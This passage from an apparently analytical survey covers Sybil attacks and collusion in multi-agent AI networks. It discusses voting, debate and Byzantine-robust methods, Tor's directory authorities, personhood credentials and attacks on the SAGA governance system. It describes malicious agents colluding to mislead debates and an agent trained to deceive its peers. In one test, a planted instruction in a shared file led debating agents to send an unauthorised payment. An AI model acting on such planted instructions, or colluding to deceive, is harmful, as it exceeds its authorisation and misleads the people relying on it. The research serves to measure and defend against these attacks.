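Measured correlations between models' errors are high. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a vote among three models on how events in prediction markets turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time, but the vote's accuracy fell short of the 91% expected from independent voters. The errors of DeepSeek and Llama, two of the models, had a correlation of 0.69. Often all three models had to work from the same incomplete or misleading evidence.

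*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem with more voters. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

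Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or underlying design. A client that wants independent opinions therefore needs suppliers with different models as well as different owners, but under A2A it cannot see which model another agent uses.

Voting can still work for questions with many possible wrong answers. If honest agents' mistakes are scattered, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Colluding agents can take away this advantage by agreeing on one wrong answer.

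### Debate

In a debate, agents read one another's arguments and may change their answers before a final decision. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debates among five agents, up to three of them malicious. A sixth agent, the orchestrator, read their final arguments and made the decision. The table shows how many answers changed from right to wrong when the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

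| Malicious agents | Agreed on one wrong answer | Each chose its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

Coordination more than doubled the damage that three attackers did, which is a reason to worry about identities with a common owner. The colluding majority still usually lost. It would have won every simple vote, but the orchestrator weighed the evidence instead of counting votes. At most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Newer models resisted three colluders better, and only 3.3% of answers changed when all the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra.

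The orchestrator is then the weak point. When Liu and colleagues made it malicious, the attack succeeded every time.

Debate can also spread a bad idea. In one test, the task was only to update an address, but the researchers had altered a shared file to direct agents to a second file, which contained an instruction to make a payment. The task did not authorise the agents to read the second file. An agent working alone read it but only updated the address. In the group, two of the five agents initially recommended an unauthorised payment, all five supported it after the debate, and the orchestrator sent the money.

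Other experiments found honest agents easier to sway. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Amayuelas and colleagues in which one adversary among three agents lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one of four agents to mislead the others, which cut accuracy from 69% to 25% on a small model. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed the effect.

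The number of agents on each side probably matters in debates too. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents who start in a correct majority end with the right answer more than 97% of the time, and that weaker models struggle to judge the quality of others' arguments. An attacker with enough Sybil identities can put honest agents in the minority from the start.

### Ignoring the worst neighbours

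Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different neighbours. Decades of work have produced methods that let honest machines agree as long as the number of Byzantine ones stays below a set limit.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of these methods to language models. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of the lowest-scoring ones if they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest.

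One experiment tested a newer method on competition mathematics, using four honest agents that ran on GPT-5.6-sol and three hostile agents. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of problems. Under an earlier method, in which agents report their own confidence, the figure was 10.0% because the hostile agents always claimed to be certain.

The honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion started, so in this test the method only limited the harm from the discussion. In other tests it improved accuracy. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, with one hostile agent present, it raised the weaker agents' accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%. The method uses a lot of computation, because seven agents need 91 model calls to discuss one question for six rounds.

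The method assumes that no honest agent has more than F bad neighbours, an assumption that Sybil and eclipse attacks break. If F is 3 and an attacker controls four of an agent's six neighbours, at least one hostile answer gets through each round. The audits against eclipse attacks described earlier would not guarantee that limit of F, because they bound only the average share of hostile contacts.

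*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) addresses the danger of a hostile leader. Several agents answer at the same time and others score the answers, so no single agent decides. An attacker with many identities could try to fill both roles.

### Small groups with assigned attackers

All these experiments used between three and ten agents, and some of the percentages are based on very few cases. In the chain experiment, honest groups using Qwen solved only 38 runs, and the malicious agent took part in about half to two-thirds of them, so each Qwen figure is based on about 20 to 25 runs. The percentages in Liu and colleagues' table are consistent with a total of 53 or 54 questions, in which case the results for one colluder and two differ by a single answer.

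Larger groups are not necessarily safer. Abedini and colleagues found that an attacker had less influence among eight agents than among four, but they kept the number of attackers at one. In an open market, an attacker could add identities as the group grew.

The researchers also decided in advance which agents would be malicious. No agent had to get a place through a directory, build up a rating or pay a fee, so the results cannot show how often a malicious agent would get hired. Because most of the attackers followed simple instructions, a low success rate may partly reflect a weak attacker. The agent that Ju and colleagues trained did far more damage than earlier attackers in the same kind of debate.

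### Checking a file and checking an answer

The researchers could count failures because they already knew the right answers. A client that delegates a real task usually doesn't.

A client with a file's hash can reject a false copy even if a thousand Sybil identities vouch for it. Some delegated work is almost as easy to check. Reid and colleagues point out that software can be tested automatically and that its errors show up quickly. But tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so code can pass them and still contain something harmful.

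Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to assess it, and a long-term plan has no correct version to compare it with. The client therefore has to rely on someone's judgement, and an attacker can gain by supplying the judges. The AgentRank-UC simulation also did not test this attack, since it recorded the quality of every job correctly.

A client can reduce the work by carefully checking a random sample of jobs. If it checks one job in ten and agents cannot tell which, an agent that cheats on five jobs has a 41% chance of being caught at least once. An agent that cheats only once, on the job most worth stealing from, has a 10% chance of being caught. Sampling therefore suits large numbers of small jobs, but the client would do better to check every job that could cause a serious loss.

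If the client hires another agent to do the checking, that agent should run on a different model and have a different owner. The client could not be sure of either if it found the agent in the same open directory.

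## Authorities and credentials that vouch for identities

Douceur's proof applies only to networks without a trusted authority, so a network's designers can avoid the proof's conclusion by appointing an authority to determine which identities belong to different principals. They must then decide what the authority should certify, who will do the certifying, and what happens if the authority fails or cheats.

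### How Tor's authorities agree on a list

Tor's directory authorities have long done a limited version of this job. There are nine, and gk describes most of their operators as trusted volunteers. According to nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health*, one runs on the network of Riseup, a US activist collective, and another on that of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The Tor software comes with a list of the authorities, which the Tor Project's specification discourages users from changing because an attacker could exploit the differences between users to separate them.

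Tor relays regularly send the authorities signed descriptions of themselves. Once an hour, each authority sends the others a vote listing the relays it believes exist and work. The authorities fetch any missing votes, compute the result, sign it and exchange signatures, which takes ten minutes in all. The Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes* requires more than half of all authorities to include a relay before it gets onto the final list. Authorities that fail to vote still count toward the total, so with nine authorities a relay needs five votes.

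The Tor Project's *Consensus Health* page for 13 November 2026 shows that eight authorities signed a list of 9,420 running relays. Their own counts ranged from 8,920 to 9,483, so a user who relied on a single authority would have seen a somewhat different network.

This process protects users better against eclipse attacks than against Sybil attacks. Everyone works from the same signed list, and a dishonest machine that passes it on cannot delete a relay without invalidating the signatures. IPFS has no such list, which is why a few dozen nodes could make a record disappear. But the signatures don't show that the relays have different owners, and the hundreds of relays in the KAX17 group were all on the list.

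An agent network could adopt the same method for the machines that run its directory. This assumes the list stays short enough for every participant to download, which seems realistic for directory nodes but less so for hundreds of thousands of agents.

### Limits per address and removals

Tor's authorities accept at most eight relays per internet address. When an address has more, they keep the ones that are running and have the most bandwidth, and flag the rest as "Sybil", according to an older version of the Tor Project's specification. In *Proposal 109*, Mathewson (2007) recalled a first reaction that the rule was "a silly bandaid", but supported it because attackers would at least have to obtain more addresses.

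Georg (2023), in *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*, called the latest increase in Tor's limit, to eight relays per IP address, a stopgap. Operators run several relays on one machine because Tor's relay software cannot make full use of modern processors. A rewritten version that would remove this need was still years away. The limit was still eight in November 2026.

Removing suspect relays takes more work. Staff usually write to the operator first, because many odd-looking relays are just misconfigured. If that fails, they propose a removal to the authorities. According to the Tor Project's *How to deal with bad relays*, seven of the nine authorities typically apply these proposals, and the other two apply none. A relay stays on the list as long as five authorities include it, so a removal works only if at least five of the seven apply it. The authorities can also restrict a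 relay to the middle of a connection, where it sees neither the user's address nor the destination, which is useful when staff have suspicions but no proof.

In January 2020, the Tor Project set up a dedicated team to find and reject bad relays. gk writes that mistrust between volunteers, staff and authorities had made this work harder. *Guidelines and processes for our bad relay work* explains that the team discusses cases on a private mailing list, so some of the mistrust may be unavoidable. Publishing every detection method would help attackers avoid being caught, but secrecy makes it hard for honest operators to check whether the team treats them fairly.

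After relay removals in 2021, one operator complained that the Tor Project was increasingly controlling the network and might become subject to Swiss and EU rules for online platforms. Koppen (2021), in *Recent rejection of relays*, replied that the Tor Project does not run the network. A follow-up message in the same thread added that a majority of the authorities had made the decision. That is formally correct, but the authorities act mostly on the advice of Tor Project staff.

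Tor's authorities can also remove relays for reasons other than Sybil attacks. The Tor Project's *Safeguarding the Tor network* reports that they voted out relays connected with a for-profit scheme. Some of the operators did not know what project they were contributing to, and others ran relays in places that were unsafe for them. There may have been good reasons to remove these relays, but the operators could well have been separate people.

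### Nine machines as a target

A small group of authorities is also easier to attack than thousands of relays. In January 2021, attackers requested the relay list so often that an authority's traffic exceeded 400 megabits per second, and the authorities could not produce a new list for several hours.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor*, showed in a simulated network that flooding five of the nine authorities with traffic for five minutes prevents them from agreeing on a list. The attack works because votes must arrive within a fixed time. The team estimated that an attacker could keep this up for $53.28 a month.

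They write that the whole network would become unavailable, because a list expires after three hours. Tor's specification, however, lets clients use an expired list for another 24 hours while they look for a new one, so many users might notice nothing until the second day.

The proposed fix is a protocol that waits during an interruption and finishes when connections recover. In tests, it worked with connections as slow as 10 megabits per second. But it tolerates only two faulty or dishonest authorities, while a protocol with fixed deadlines can in theory tolerate four. Luo and colleagues told the Tor Project about the problem in December 2024 and had received no direct response when they published.

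*Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* describes a flaw that would let a dishonest authority insert false relay information by sending different votes to different authorities. As a temporary remedy, the researchers set up a service that downloads the relay list from every authority and checks that the copies match, all within five minutes of each publication.

### Starting nodes

Bitcoin and IPFS have no authorities of this kind, but new nodes in both networks depend on parties chosen by the software's developers. A new Bitcoin node starts with no peers, so it gets the addresses of other nodes from a handful of servers whose names are built into the program. A new IPFS node connects to bootstrap nodes, such as the one that researchers attacked with Protocol Labs' permission.

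Starting nodes have less power than Tor's authorities because they supply addresses without certifying who owns them, and a node no longer needs them once it has found honest contacts. One honest starting node may be enough to introduce a newcomer to the real network, whereas Tor users need most of the authorities to be honest. But if every starting node a newcomer reaches is hostile, the newcomer is eclipsed from the start.

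### What a credential can show

Tor's authorities judge relays mainly by how they behave. A credential instead lets a participant prove something about itself. People often confuse three things it might prove.

| What the credential shows | What others can do with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| This key is the same as before | Recognise a past partner | Who holds the key |
| This agent answers to a known principal | Assign blame and set limits per principal | Whether the principal has other identities |
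| This principal holds only one identity | Count principals | Whether the principal is honest |

In the Tokyo example, five booking agents could each prove that they hold the same key as last month, even if all five belong to one travel agency. If each had to name a certified owner, the assistant would see the agency's name five times. The agency could avoid this by setting up five companies, unless the certifier also checked that no two of them had the same owner.

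The holder of a decentralized identifier (DID) creates it from a public key, without a registrar. The DID leads to a document that lists the holder's keys and contact addresses. The holder proves control of the DID by signing a message, but this shows only that the key is the same as before. A signed agent card does much the same for a description of an agent's skills. If someone also checks that the key belongs to a web domain, the card can be linked to the domain's owner, but one owner can have many domains.

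### An accountability framework and its "Sybil resistance"

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) combines DIDs with a record of who is responsible. Its framework has four parts: a hash of the agent's model, measurements of its behaviour, a DID, and a signed statement in which an owner gives the agent limited powers. For example, an owner might allow an agent to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days.

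The behavioural part is meant to expose an owner who replaces the program behind a well-rated name. In the paper's example, an agent normally answers in 200 milliseconds, and the system raises an alarm if its response time changes by more than 45 milliseconds. A replacement that took 280 milliseconds would trigger the alarm, but one that took 230 would not. Ramil and colleagues give this only as a worked example and do not report a test with real agents.

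The theorem titled "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" covers only impersonation, according to a remark in the paper. The proof shows that nobody can pass as a registered agent without its private key. The paper's formal model also requires every agent to have a different identifier, but one owner can still have a thousand agents with a thousand identifiers.

They rely on blockchain fees, which they expect to make mass registration "prohibitively expensive", but similar fees have not prevented it under ERC-8004.

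The owner's identity can also go unverified, because the framework lets owners identify themselves with a DID, which anyone can create. Unless somebody has checked who controls that DID, it links the agent only to another cryptographic key. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that if a pseudonymous owner causes damage, their system can recover only the money the owner deposited in advance.

Even so, naming an accountable owner can be very useful if the owner's identity is hard to replace. A registry could ban all of a thief's agents at once, count their ratings of any one supplier as a single rating, and require one deposit to cover them all. These measures can work even if some principals have two or three identities.

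### One credential per person

Counting principals requires someone to check for duplicates. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes how an issuer could do this without learning what people do online. The issuer, which might be a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential. The person can then prove to a website, without giving a name, that they hold one.

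In one common design, the holder's phone stores a secret number. When the holder registers with an agent directory, the phone hashes this number together with the directory's name and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret belongs to someone on the issuer's list without revealing who. The same person always gets the same hash at the same directory, so the directory can refuse a second account. A different service gets an unrelated hash, so the two services cannot match their users by comparing hashes.

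World ID, the best-known deployment, uses a design of this kind. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, turns the image into a code and compares it with earlier registrations. Other projects avoid biometrics by requiring people to be present at the same time. Encointer has members meet in small groups at randomly chosen places, since nobody can attend two meetings at once. Idena holds simultaneous sessions in which members have two minutes to solve puzzles. This method works only as long as software can't solve the puzzles.

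In all of these systems, a thief who steals a phone may be able to use the credential on it. The issuer can respond by making credentials expire and requiring holders to prove themselves again, and each stolen credential gives the thief only one identity per service. But the privacy protection makes recovery harder, because the issuer can't tell services which account the thief has been using.

People may also rent out their credentials willingly. If renting one cost $20, an attacker could get a thousand identities for $20,000, and each would pass a check that it belonged to a real person. Requiring regular renewal in person would make renting less convenient. Owners also risk being banned from a service themselves if it bans the rented account, and they cannot return under a new name. This makes personhood credentials a stronger defence against whitewashing than against an attacker who can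 afford a single large attack.

A system that requires a credential excludes people who lack the necessary documents, live far from an enrolment office or do not want to give biometric data. It can also reject people by mistake, and this becomes more likely as more people register. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. A newcomer has a 1% chance of a false match if ten million people are registered, and a 63% chance if a billion are. A real system would need a lower error rate or a second check.

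The usual remedy for exclusion is to have several issuers that use different methods. But if the issuers don't compare their records, one person may get a credential from each. With three issuers, one dishonest person among seven could hold three of the nine identities, if the six honest people have one each. A network that can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only a seventh of the people behind them being hostile. Sharing records would prevent this but reduce privacy.

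Zero-knowledge proofs protect people's privacy when they use a credential, but people still have to trust the issuer when they enrol. Because a person can't change their iris the way they can change a stolen password, some designs keep the original biometric data on the person's own device or process it only in encrypted form. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy protection would make these hard to find. Publishing the number of credentials issued in each place would expose a large fraud, though probably not a small one.

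### Many agents under one credential

A personhood credential can allow its holder to run more than one agent. One person could lawfully run 40 agents, each with its own key and a signed statement linking it to the owner's account at the directory. The owner could remain anonymous, but the directory's records would show that all 40 have the same owner.

The directory could then list all of an owner's agents but count them as one participant. An assistant that asked for five independent suppliers would get at most one of the 40, and the 40 agents' votes and ratings of other agents would count once. Short-lived agents would not need new credentials, since the owner could sign a new statement for each.

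This works less well for companies, because they are not people. If an employee registered an airline's agents, those agents would depend on the employee's credential. A network could certify companies separately, but one person can own several. The network would then have to decide whether two firms with a common owner count as independent, which is as much a question of competition law as of engineering.

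### SAGA: a provider that knows every owner

SAGA is a governance system for AI agents, and its software is publicly available. It puts much of this into practice, but without the anonymity. Users register with a real-world identity, which a central provider checks through an outside login service. Each person may have one account but several agents. This limit on accounts is therefore only as reliable as the login service's checks.

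The provider also controls which agents may contact each other. Suppose a booking agent wants to reach Ann's assistant. The provider checks Ann's rules and how many contacts she still allows, then gives the booking agent the assistant's signed contact details and a one-time key. The two agents use the key to create an access token that expires after a set time or number of requests. If Ann's assistant misbehaves, she can have the provider revoke it.

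All of this assumes an honest provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, examined what happens if an attacker takes over part of it. SAGA's designers had suggested running the provider on several machines so that it would survive crashes. The method they suggested copes with machines that stop working but not with machines that lie, so an attacker needs to control only a minority of them, including the current leader. The team carried out 16 attacks on its own installation:

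| What the compromised provider did | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Kept users or agents out of the system | 2 |
| Admitted users without checking that they were real people | 1 |
| Copied private data | 2 |
| Ignored or altered owners' instructions, such as revoking an agent | 2 |
| Allowed contacts that an owner had forbidden | 4 |
| Blocked contacts that an owner had allowed | 5 |

Eight of the attacks mainly violated integrity, meaning that the system recorded or did something wrong. Six mainly violated availability, and two mainly violated confidentiality.

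The attack on identity checks would let someone create any number of Sybil identities with valid registrations. Blocking an agent's permitted contacts could isolate it much as an eclipse attack does. If the provider corrupts someone's registration, the rule of one account per person may prevent them from registering again, even after an honest provider takes over, because the system already has an account in their name.

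### What it costs to check the provider

Laws and colleagues tested several defences. One replicates the provider so that the system can tolerate copies that give false answers, and it needs at least four copies to tolerate one faulty one. In another, the cloud operator monitors the provider by comparing all requests and replies with the changes in the database. In the third, users audit the provider with test accounts, for example by revoking an agent and then trying to reach it. A hybrid replicates only the part of the registry that holds the most sensitive agents and monitors the rest.

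| Defence | Requests handled, compared with plain SAGA | Time to arrange a contact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.3 seconds |
| Full replication | About 1% | 2.5 seconds |
| Monitoring | About 95% | 0.3 seconds |
| Auditing | About 85% | 0.3 seconds |
| Hybrid, with a tenth of the registry replicated | – | 0.6 seconds |

A user would hardly notice the extra two seconds for full replication, since the language models in the test tasks took between 8 and 34 seconds to run. The loss of capacity matters more, because a busy registry would need far more machines to serve the same number of agents.

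Monitoring detected every attack in the test after a short delay. It requires trusting whoever runs the monitor, so it helps against a hacked provider but not against a dishonest cloud operator.

Auditing works by chance. If each check has a probability α of meeting an attack and always recognises one, the probability of at least one detection in n checks is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

In the experiment, the provider misbehaved in 30% of requests and users made 12 useful checks a minute, so they had a 98.6% chance of detecting the misbehavior within a minute. If the provider misbehaved only once in 10,000 requests, detecting it at the same rate of checking would take about 14 hours on average. If it lied only to one chosen victim, other people's test accounts would never detect it. Laws and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the provider treats auditors like everyone else.

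A compromised machine can copy personal data while answering every request correctly, so neither replication nor auditing prevents this. Replication also assumes that the replicas fail independently. One dishonest administrator could control all four machines if a single company runs them, whereas Tor's authorities have separate operators. Dividing the replicas among several organisations would reduce that risk, but each organisation would then hold the users' personal data.
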